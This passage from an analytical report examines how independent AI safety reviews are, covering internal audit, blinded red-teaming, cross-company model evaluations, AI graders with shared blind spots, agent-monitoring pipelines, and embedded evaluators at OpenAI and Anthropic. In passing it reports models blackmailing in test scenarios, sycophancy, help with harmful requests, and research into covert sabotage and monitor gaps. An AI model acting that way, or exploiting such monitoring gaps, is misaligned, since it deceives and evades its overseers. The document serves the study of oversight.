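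Internal audit helps more with subordination than with the other three tests. If the board appoints the chief audit executive, sets her pay and has the sole power to dismiss her, she doesn't depend on the executive who approves launches. At OpenAI she could report to the Safety and Security Committee, which would then have a source of information besides the executives it oversees. The company would still pay her, though, and she would be no more independent than the board. Gomez and colleagues cite a warning by Schuett that genuine independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders.

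Auditors pass the participation test only if they did not help build what they audit. This could make recruitment harder, because the people who best understand a safety filter are often the ones who made it. Gomez and colleagues say auditors from technical or safety teams need a clear cooling-off period before they check controls they helped design.

Internal audit does little to help a review pass the consultation and acquaintance tests. Auditors have to interview the people whose work they check, and after a few years will know many of them well. Gomez and colleagues count this closeness as an advantage because auditors learn how people really do the work. A company could keep this advantage and reduce the risk to independence by logging interviews and moving auditors between areas from time to time.

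### Who does the audits, and what they may see

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Its own auditors already work inside its security systems, but outsiders may feel that the company is checking its own work. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner. Monzo, a British online bank, fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. But an AI company that outsourced its audit would have to share very sensitive information with the firm, and the firm might also hope to sell it consultancy.

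Gomez and colleagues prefer a mix of in-house and outside review, in which a chief audit executive on the company's staff brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive material can stay with employees, while the specialists work from written answers and checklists. This reduces the risk of leaks but makes the specialists a weaker check. If only the chief audit executive can read the logs, a specialist who relies on her account won't discover what she overlooked or left out. The arrangement may therefore improve the appearance of independence more than it improves actual independence.

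The same problem affects any auditor with limited access. Gomez and colleagues divide the information that auditors might need into four kinds:

- Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows who is supposed to be responsible for what.
- Procedural information, such as the written method for an evaluation, shows how a control should work.
- Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows whether staff follow the procedure.
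- Technical information, such as system logs and the model itself, shows whether the controls work.

An auditor with only the first two kinds of information can confirm that a company has a sensible rule, but not that anyone follows it. Gomez and colleagues cite audits concerning Boeing's 737 MAX that found staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Technical information is the most dangerous to share, because a thief who obtained a model could use it without any of the company's safeguards. The proposal suggests supervised rooms, time limits and monitored sessions. OpenAI has used a similar arrangement with Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people. Apollo got access to two models' private reasoning text for a limited time and at a limited rate. If a company refuses even this access, its auditors should say openly that they can give only limited assurance.

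Deciding how often to audit is harder. Internal auditors in other industries typically review high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI releases come roughly every 110 days, so three could come out between annual audits. Quarterly audits would keep the findings more current, but they would take a lot of time from the staff who do the safety work. The proposal recommends them mainly after serious incidents or for the areas of highest risk. It also suggests short reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, and automated checks on things like access controls, though somebody then has to check the automated system.

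Even six weeks is much too slow for an evaluator who sees a strange result two days before a launch. Internal auditors can check in advance that she has a way to report such a result, and check afterwards that her warning reached the right people, but someone else has to judge the result itself. Internal audit can therefore supplement a pre-release review but is a poor substitute for one.

The proposal draws on practice in banks and other industries, not on trials at AI companies. As of December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone was checking AI developers' governance as a whole or whether developers followed their own safety frameworks. The outside checks they found were mostly of particular abilities and safeguards, or for standard security certificates.

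### Blind teams

A red-teamer who knows that three colleagues failed to get past a filter may give up sooner. As in blind fingerprint verification, the company could give her the filter without telling her what they found. It could also give her several unlabelled models, including older versions, so she doesn't know which one is waiting for release.

When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, Anthropic used a form of blinding. An AI model scored the conversations without seeing which model had produced them (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). The blinding worked except in rare cases when a model identified itself in its answers.

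Human testers would probably guess the model more often. A red-teamer who has spent months with her employer's models may recognise their style, and someone who helped build a filter will recognise it. To find out how well the blinding worked, the company could ask testers afterwards which model they thought they were testing.

A company can also use blinding to test its reviewers. One team trains a fault into a model, such as a tendency to give bad advice on one subject, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. A company can create these test cases, whereas the FBI struggled to make decoy fingerprints. If some teams can see the training data and others can only talk to the model, the company may also learn how much reviewers' access matters. The company should include some models with no planted fault, so that the teams don't know there is always something to find.

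One or two exercises provide little evidence of how good a team is. If a team finds eight of ten planted faults, the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. Planted faults may also be easier to find than accidental ones, because people can only plant faults they have thought of.

Blinding helps most with the consultation test, since the reviewer doesn't hear the earlier conclusion. It helps with the acquaintance test only if she can't tell whose work she is checking. She still fails the subordination test because blinding doesn't change who employs her, but it can reduce the harm, since a tester who doesn't know which model her manager wants to launch can't favor it.

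Blinding protects the reviewer only until she learns which model she tested. If her report is harsh, she may then have to defend it to the same manager and be tempted to soften it. In DeAngelo's terms, blinding raises the chance of finding a fault more than the chance of reporting it. The company can reduce this problem by having her file a dated report before anyone tells her which model it concerns.

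### Exchanges between rival developers

Companies can also have their testers evaluate a competitor's models, so that the testers don't depend on the people they judge. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic ran its in-house tests on four OpenAI models, and OpenAI ran its own on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its safety filters to allow the tests, and both published their findings on 27 August.

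This arrangement does well on two of the tests. Anthropic's researchers had not built OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could not promote or dismiss them. The acquaintance test is harder to meet because safety researchers at rival companies often know each other. The arrangement only partly met the consultation test, since the companies showed each other their results before publication to prevent misunderstandings. Letting each company correct the other's mistakes is sensible, but readers would need to see the earlier drafts to know whether the reviewers softened a harsh finding.

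None of the four tests covers a rival's own interests. A competitor may want to expose faults, but each company also knew that the other was about to publish a report on it, which gave both a reason to soften their criticism.

In the published results, each company reported both strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Bowman and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer, behaved as well as Anthropic's own models overall, or better. The researchers were more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which often helped simulated users who asked for things like bomb recipes. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, agreeing with users and flattering them too much. OpenAI (2025) reported that the Claude models slightly outperformed o3 at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but refused up to 70 per cent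 of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts.

Each company knew less about the other's models than about its own, and this affected the tests. Anthropic gave models access to tools such as a command line through a text-only method it had designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6 per cent of all conversations. Anthropic had also built one set of scenarios around Claude's known weaknesses, including a tendency to blackmail people in certain fictional situations. OpenAI's tests of conflicting instructions used prompts that had worked against particular models in earlier red-teaming. A model can look safer on tests like these just because their designers had a different model in mind. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

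Using different tests was also one of the main benefits. OpenAI wrote that some of Anthropic's scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, covered areas outside OpenAI's usual priorities. This fits the argument that a second reviewer is most useful when she misses different faults than the first. An in-house team could do the same by borrowing another company's tests, even if no outsider runs them.

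But the exercise came too late to affect any release, because all six models were already public. Anthropic did not have access to GPT-5, which OpenAI launched that August, and it could not run tests that needed the models' private reasoning text. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from competitors, so such exchanges are unlikely to replace a review before launch.

Bowman and colleagues wrote that closely coordinated exercises would probably remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much organising. They thought that publishing the tests for everyone to use would be easier to scale. That would spread good tests, but if OpenAI's staff run Anthropic's tests on OpenAI's models, the reviewers still work for OpenAI. OpenAI could also train its next model on the published tests, deliberately or by accident.

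### AI models as graders

In the exchange, Anthropic based its misuse scores on about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and another 250 of 80 turns. People would need a very long time to read them all, so Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 score them. OpenAI also used automatic graders for some of its tests.

A developer chooses its AI grader, writes the grader's instructions and can retrain it, which gives the developer more control over the grader than a manager has over an employee. The subordination and acquaintance tests don't apply to the grader in the usual way, because it doesn't earn a salary or have friends on the training team.

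A more serious problem is that models from one developer may share faults, because the developer is likely to train them on similar data, by similar methods, and with the same ideas about what counts as harmful. Take the researcher who never thought of hacking requests disguised as homework. If his company's grader was trained on the same examples as the model it grades, it may also misclassify help with hacking as harmless tutoring and give the model full marks.

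The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs* describes a study by Goel and colleagues of more than 130 language models. The researchers measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would predict. For example, if two models each get 90 out of 100 questions right and their errors are unrelated, there should be about one question that both get wrong. If there are six, their errors have a correlation of about 0.56 under the formula for two reviewers.

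Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after controlling for differences in performance. They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, choosing a grader from a different developer will help less than it seems to, because the best models from different companies will share some blind spots. The researchers have not yet extended their measure to free-text answers, which are what a safety grader usually judges.

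Hiding a model's name from the grader doesn't solve this problem. In the exchange, Claude Opus 4 usually couldn't see whether it was scoring a Claude model or an OpenAI one, but if the grader shares an error with the model it is scoring, an answer that reflects that error will look right to it either way. The good results for o3 suggest that the grader had no crude preference for Anthropic's models, but they can't show whether it overlooked faults it shares with those models.

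A grader can also be less accurate with some models than with others. OpenAI tested whether models would answer forbidden questions when users disguised them, using 60 questions with about 20 variations each. The Claude models seemed to do slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of this gap came from errors by the automatic grader.

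In one case, a landlord wanted a professional-sounding way to turn away tenants who were old or disabled or had babies. Claude Sonnet 4 refused outright, and the grader correctly counted this as a success. Claude Opus 4 told the landlord to apply the same lawful criteria to everyone, such as credit score and rental history, and the grader wrongly counted this as a failure. OpenAI found that such errors affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models. They usually occurred when a model declined or redirected a request subtly rather than bluntly.

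These errors show why people need to read some of the conversations themselves, including ones the grader passed, though the errors don't prove that the grader favoured OpenAI's models. People who read only the apparent failures will find where the grader was too harsh but never where it was too lenient, and lenient mistakes are more dangerous in a safety test.

Anthropic's staff found that their AI grader was most reliable on serious misuse, such as requests for help with an attack. It was often poor at following complicated scenarios about deception, and they decided not to publish scores for those. For release decisions, a company could follow this precedent by using AI graders where people have checked that they work, and having people read the conversations where the graders do badly.

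### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research its own models do. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the figures use a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

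Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way to tell the public more about what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings.

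The index therefore fails the participation test almost literally, because Claude models rated how much of the research Claude had done. Many of the ratings must also be close calls. Suppose an engineer gives Claude a one-line instruction and then corrects it twice. A rater could say that Claude led under supervision or that it worked under close direction. If Claude models tend to overrate Claude's part in such cases, the 26 per cent figure will be too high.

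Anthropic might want the figure to be high or low, since a high number could impress investors but could also strengthen the case for regulation. The trend may also be right even if the rater is biased. If the ratings were equally generous in February and August, Claude's share of the work still grew a great deal. But if a company switches to a newer model for its later ratings, some of the change may come from the rater rather than the work.

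Anthropic could check the AI's ratings by having people rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing them, and having another developer's model rate the same sample. It could then publish how often the three sets of ratings differ, especially on whether a task is AL3 or AL4. If the human raters were Anthropic engineers, they would have to skip their own projects, or the check would have the same fault as the index.

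People's answers are not necessarily better than a model's. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research, which relied partly on a survey of how people used Anthropic's models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample and the survey's wording, among other things, and its own earlier research had shown that accurate answers to questions like these are hard to get.

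METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an outside estimate on a related question, based on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI was responsible for much of the increase. This makes it more plausible that Claude's contribution is large, but it doesn't confirm the 26 per cent, because the index measures who does the work rather than how fast the models improve.

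Anthropic also reported how it monitors the AI agents that do this research, about 30,000 of which were working on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Raj reports that the monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of the most urgent, or one in 2,000, go to people. If an AI model makes that selection and has the same blind spots as the agents, people may never see the transcripts they most need to read. Anthropic could estimate how often this happens by having people read a random sample of transcripts that the system did not flag.

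## Outside and embedded evaluators of AI companies

An AI company's own testers fail the subordination test because the company whose model they judge can fire them. An outside evaluator works for someone else and usually had no part in building the model. But she can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets her in, and the developer decides what she sees and how much she may publish. She is in a similar position to the freelance radiologist, except that she mostly needs access rather than money. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and AI companies, with potential conflicts of interest and no uniform rules.

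Embedded evaluators work inside the company. METR reported an early example in March 2026, in which one of its staff spent three weeks red-teaming some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents. An embedded evaluator can learn much more than an outsider who only sends questions to a finished model. But she also gets to know the people who built the model and can talk to them in private, so the acquaintance and consultation tests are harder to pass.

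### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI systems, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, on 4 December 2025. METR staff contributed to the standard, which covers independence, access and transparency (METR, *November 2025 progress report*).

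Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the standard and quotes several of its rules on independence. The main ones are:

- Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it.
- Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts "relevant to the evaluation". More specific questions cover, for example, whether the developer's competitors own shares in the evaluator, and whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

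Section 2.2 tests whole organisations for subordination, and no in-house team can pass it. Section 2.4 mostly relies on disclosure. An evaluator who answers "yes" to one of its questions seems to owe readers an explanation but doesn't automatically have to withdraw.

The Forum's members wrote the standard and now apply it to their own work, which gives outsiders a reason to check whether the standard is too lenient. Engineers and accountants have also written rules for themselves.

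### How Transluce applies the standard

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* is an example of the kind of policy that section 2.3 requires. Suppose Transluce evaluates a new Claude model to inform the public. The policy would treat members of its staff as follows:

| Staff member | Result under the policy |
|---|---|
| Also works for Anthropic | Transluce must recuse her |
| Has a husband with a large holding of Anthropic shares | Transluce must recuse her |
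| Left Anthropic last month and sold her shares | She reports any potential conflict, and Transluce decides what to do |
| Is a close friend of the researcher who trained the model | She reports any potential conflict, and Transluce decides what to do |
| Owns shares in OpenAI | She reports any potential conflict, and Transluce decides what to do |

In the last three cases, Transluce can recuse the person or have others check their work more closely. Board members who oversee an evaluation must also report conflicts, but the automatic recusal covers only people who carry out the evaluation.

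Transluce refuses funding that would give the funder editorial control. Its policy allows it to accept money from AI developers, but it received none from the companies themselves in 2025 and had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy in November 2026. However, OpenAI employees contributed 6 per cent of its 2025 revenue and Anthropic employees contributed 32 per cent, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings.

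The radiologist depended on her hospital for a similar share of her income, but Anthropic does not decide where its employees donate. Many of these employees probably own Anthropic shares, though, so a report that damaged the company could leave them with less to give. It would help to know how many donors there were, because offending one of 50 engineers would put less of Transluce's funding at risk than offending a single co-founder who gave the whole 32 per cent.

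The two percentages also leave some donors out, because the policy counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there when making the gift. Someone who left Anthropic in May and donated in June would not count, even if all her wealth was still in the company's shares. A rich investor who had never worked there would not count either.

Publishing the figures is still much better than the usual silence about donors. METR is stricter about funding. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR takes no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees. It does accept free access to models and free tokens.

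### Conditions for embedded evaluators

In September 2026 several heads of AI companies called for outsiders to work inside their laboratories. The Forum responded on 18 September with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI adviser, who now heads an institute for AI evaluation. They set out five conditions:

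1. Evaluators must be independent and have full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
2. Each company should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings. They should be able to talk to the company's board without going through its managers, and the company may remove material before publication only for a limited time and for reasons such as privacy or security.
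4. Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

These conditions are stricter than AEF-1 on ownership because the letter rules out ownership by any frontier AI company. Section 2.2 of AEF-1 applies only to the developer under evaluation, so a competitor could control the evaluator without violating it.

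Private talks between evaluators and researchers are worth the risk that a persuasive researcher will win the evaluator over, although the demand for them seems to conflict with the consultation test. Researchers may keep quiet about faults if a manager joins every call, and the people left out are often managers, not someone like the taxpayer in an IRS appeal. The case for private talks is stronger if the evaluator keeps a log and records her own judgement before each talk.

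### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

Sam Altman pledged in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe what each will do:

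- Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months. They will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring.
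- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

Depending on the project, the assessors can see saved copies of models from different points in training, source code, training data, test results and monitoring systems. They can also talk to some of the staff responsible. This is far more access than outsiders normally get, but less than employees have. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees.

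Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees Apollo's team can talk to. If anyone else contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer who is not on the list writes to Apollo that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Apollo has to tell OpenAI before it can discuss this with her. If she repeats the claim in that discussion, Apollo can look for evidence in the monitoring records, and if it finds none, it can ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

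There is a reasonable case for attestation, because the engineer may have misunderstood what happened, and the company is easier to hold to a formal statement than to a remark over lunch. OpenAI would also find it awkward if Apollo listed a series of refusals in its report. The list of approved staff is harder to defend, because the engineer has to identify herself to her employer before she knows whether Apollo will find her information useful. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, she might well decide not to write. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, but the assessors may not know whom to ask for.

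OpenAI can also limit what Apollo sees for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. Before publication, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo is allowed to explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms protect Apollo's conclusions fairly well but make them harder for readers to check.

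The choice of questions also limits the assessments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour and wanted to analyse internal incidents, but the first phase covers only one training run. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. As thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The projects mostly address different questions, so the assessors will rarely review each other's findings.

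Goodfire's role is the least like a reviewer's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. If Goodfire helps debug a model, it becomes one of the model's makers under the participation test and should not later judge whether the model is safe to release. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign, but the possibility of another such offer gives Goodfire a strong reason to stay on friendly terms with OpenAI.

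OpenAI answers that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It plans an eight-week follow-up with Transluce in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models. That would come closer to Altman's pledge, but the current agreements fall well short of both the pledge and the letter's fifth condition.

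### METR's work at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR broader terms in October, providing six METR employees with company computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on such risks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*).

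METR is so far the only evaluator working on these terms. Anthropic has two lower tiers, and organisations in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compared METR's position to that of the bank examiners stationed in the largest banks, but regulators send those examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR.

An assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November came from an earlier arrangement with weaker terms, and people can easily confuse the two. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The table compares the rules on publication, including Apollo's at OpenAI:

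| Arrangement | What the company can have removed | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether the findings depended on it to any significant extent |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | What kind of material it was, and whether METR thinks the removal was justified |
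| Apollo's team at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How the removals affect its conclusions |

Anthropic used its right extensively in the November assessment, removing much of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk. METR disclosed this in its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and concluded that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

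METR, for example, found that nothing it saw was likely to stop Anthropic's models from improving over the next year. METR said it was not confident of this because its understanding had changed several times as it learned more. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, readers can't form their own view because Anthropic removed the analysis of the possible obstacles.

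Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR had "complete independence" to reach its own conclusions. In the same statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, but the public has to take Anthropic's word that each removal was necessary, and a company can cite the same danger to hide something embarrassing.

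The access was still useful. METR saw informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, though it treated these as very weak evidence (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). It also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). An outsider with only the public report could not have discovered this, and an employee would probably have found it hard to publish.

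### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman's main complaint in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) is about the whole network around these evaluators, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether anyone would trust a similar group of organisations to oversee oil or tobacco companies. This is mostly an argument about independence in appearance, since jobs and donations can't show that anyone softened a finding. His second article is more specific, and readers can compare most of its objections with the text of AEF-1.

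**Past jobs.** The checklist question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who resigned last week can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a METR researcher who contributed to a report covering OpenAI soon after leaving the company. The report's checklist did not mention his old job. Another researcher had advised OpenAI on AI persuasion risks and was listed as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of the same model's behaviour on mental health.

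Bak-Coleman is right about this gap, and it would be easy to close. The journal PNAS, for example, treats competing interests as relevant if they date from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

One of the evaluators on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR's checklist correctly recorded that nobody on the team worked for Anthropic at the time. That checklist question didn't cover this conflict, but METR disclosed the talks anyway, as the broader wording of section 2.4 requires. Bak-Coleman cites METR's disclosure as his source.

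Disclosure does not seem enough here. GAO counts such talks as a threat to an auditor's independence. The test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many would, particularly since Anthropic had removed much of the evidence they would need to check the work.

Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 is too soft on personal ties. The standard seems to cover shares that a spouse or dependant owns directly, but he finds no question in its checklist that would reveal that an evaluator's sister works for the developer. Section 2.4 could cover her, or a close friend, as a potential conflict, but it leaves evaluators to decide whether the relationship is "relevant", and they may not want to think it is. Transluce's policy has a similar weakness, because it requires staff to report potential conflicts but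 doesn't mention friends.

An evaluator may write a more favourable report because she wants the developer to invite her back. Section 2.2 does not prevent this, since a company can decline to invite her back without controlling her organisation or finances. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't solve this problem, and probably no rule that binds only evaluators can. The letter's fourth condition comes closer because it asks companies not to retaliate, but it doesn't guarantee that evaluators will be invited back.

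METR's experience is mildly reassuring. In May 2026 it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR). Anthropic nevertheless gave METR its broadest access five months later. But one case can't show how developers usually behave, and METR is so well known that shutting it out would attract attention. A smaller evaluator would have less protection. Transluce's first project at OpenAI lasts only six weeks, and the wider access it hopes for in 2027 depends on OpenAI. OpenAI could reduce the pressure on Transluce to soften its findings by committing to the second project before seeing the results of the first.

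**Donors' stakes.** Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors can own undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Section 2.2 would not prevent this, because a donor who owns shares in Anthropic is a separate party from Anthropic. Section 2.4 might require disclosure if the evaluator knows about the shares and considers them relevant. A specific question about major donors would be better, although an evaluator can't easily find out everything that a foundation's founder owns.

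**Competitors.** Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, section 2.4(3) would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI presumably knows about the investment and can protect itself, but readers of a harsh Goodfire report on OpenAI would also want to know that a rival owned part of Goodfire.

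The broad wording of section 2.4 could therefore cover most of these conflicts, but the specific questions that Bak-Coleman examines do not cover them. This matters because anyone can check a yes-or-no answer about the past 48 months, but only the evaluator knows which relationships she considered and dismissed as irrelevant.

### The shortage of evaluators

Defenders of the present arrangements can answer that very few people can do this work. El Destape reports that METR raised $71 million in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was still struggling to hire enough researchers (Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). People who have trained large models know where to look for faults, and most learned this at the companies that METR evaluates. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR in 2022. A permanent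 ban on former employees would remove much of the expertise that makes outside evaluation useful.

But a ban does not have to be permanent. Under a 48-month rule, Barnes would probably be free to evaluate either company by now. A wait of a year or two, as in auditing, would exclude even fewer people. While waiting, an evaluator can work on another developer's models, unless her old employer's rivalry with that developer is also a conflict. The shortage is therefore a good reason not to exclude people for old jobs, but a weak reason to let someone assess a company while she is discussing a job there.

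Another view is that evaluators with conflicts of interest should disclose their ties instead of withdrawing. METR reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports. This keeps knowledgeable people on the team, and Li's findings on grant committees suggest that losing them does some harm.

Disclosure leaves readers to correct for the bias themselves. They can do this fairly well if the evaluator publishes her data, because another expert can repeat the analysis. If the company has removed the data, readers know that the evaluator had a reason to be lenient but can't tell whether she was. Rules on ties should therefore be strictest for assessments that outsiders can't check, which include much of what embedded evaluators do.

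More neutral funding would address a different part of the problem. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, providing the first capital. This resembles the central pool that paid auditors in Gujarat, and would suit evaluators who now depend on a few donors. But the Gujarat auditors also had a right to enter the plants researchers assigned them to. METR already operates without the companies' money, but still needs a company's agreement before it can start work there.

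If an evaluator with a serious conflict of interest is the only person who understands a system, she can explain it, and a colleague with no such conflict can read the same confidential evidence and write the conclusion. This takes more staff time, but the company has to give only one more person access.

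## How independence rules are enforced, and what AI laws add

An evaluator may not recognize her own conflict of interest, so someone else has to be able to find it and act on it. Courts and audit regulators can require people to declare their ties, make them withdraw, let the parties waive an objection, inspect reviewers' work, punish violations and, as a last resort, set the decision aside. All of these measures can fail, often because the person with the conflict also applies the rule.

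### Judges who rule on their own recusal

When a party asks a US federal judge to withdraw, that judge usually decides the request, as Justice Scalia did in the Cheney case. The code of conduct that the Supreme Court adopted in November 2023 leaves this decision to each justice, and no court can correct it. This is odd, because the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments badly underestimated how much their role had swayed them. A higher court can correct a trial judge's decision, but it generally defers to the judge's view and may not consider the question until the trial is over.

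In Texas, a trial judge who declines a request to withdraw must send it to the presiding judge of the region, who decides it or assigns another judge to do so. Parties could use such requests to stall a case, so the judge who hears a groundless one can make the party who filed it pay the other side's legal fees.

Transluce's policy for AI evaluators is closer to the Texas rule, because the organisation decides whether a staff member with a potential conflict may take part. But the organisation also has an interest in finishing the project, and if it is small, it may have nobody to replace that person.

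Even a neutral person deciding whether a judge should step aside can act only on conflicts that someone has noticed. Federal judges have long had to list their shareholdings every year, and the law bars them from hearing a case if they own even one share in a party. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal compared the lists with court records and found that 131 judges had heard 685 cases since 2010 involving companies in which they or their families held shares. The judges had declared the shares, but nobody had reliably checked them against the cases. Some judges blamed misspelled company names, which their courts' conflict-checking software had failed to match. In response, Congress required the courts in 2022 to put the lists online, where the parties can check them.

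### Waivers, and cases in which everyone has a conflict

When parties can waive an objection to a judge, the federal judges' code of conduct requires that they have a chance to discuss the waiver without the judge present, which makes it easier for them to refuse.

An AI developer's consent should not be enough to excuse a conflict of interest in an auditor it hires. A waiver makes sense when it comes from the people a biased decision could hurt, but a careless audit would mostly hurt members of the public, and nobody asks for their consent. The developer may be glad to overlook a tie that makes the auditor lenient.

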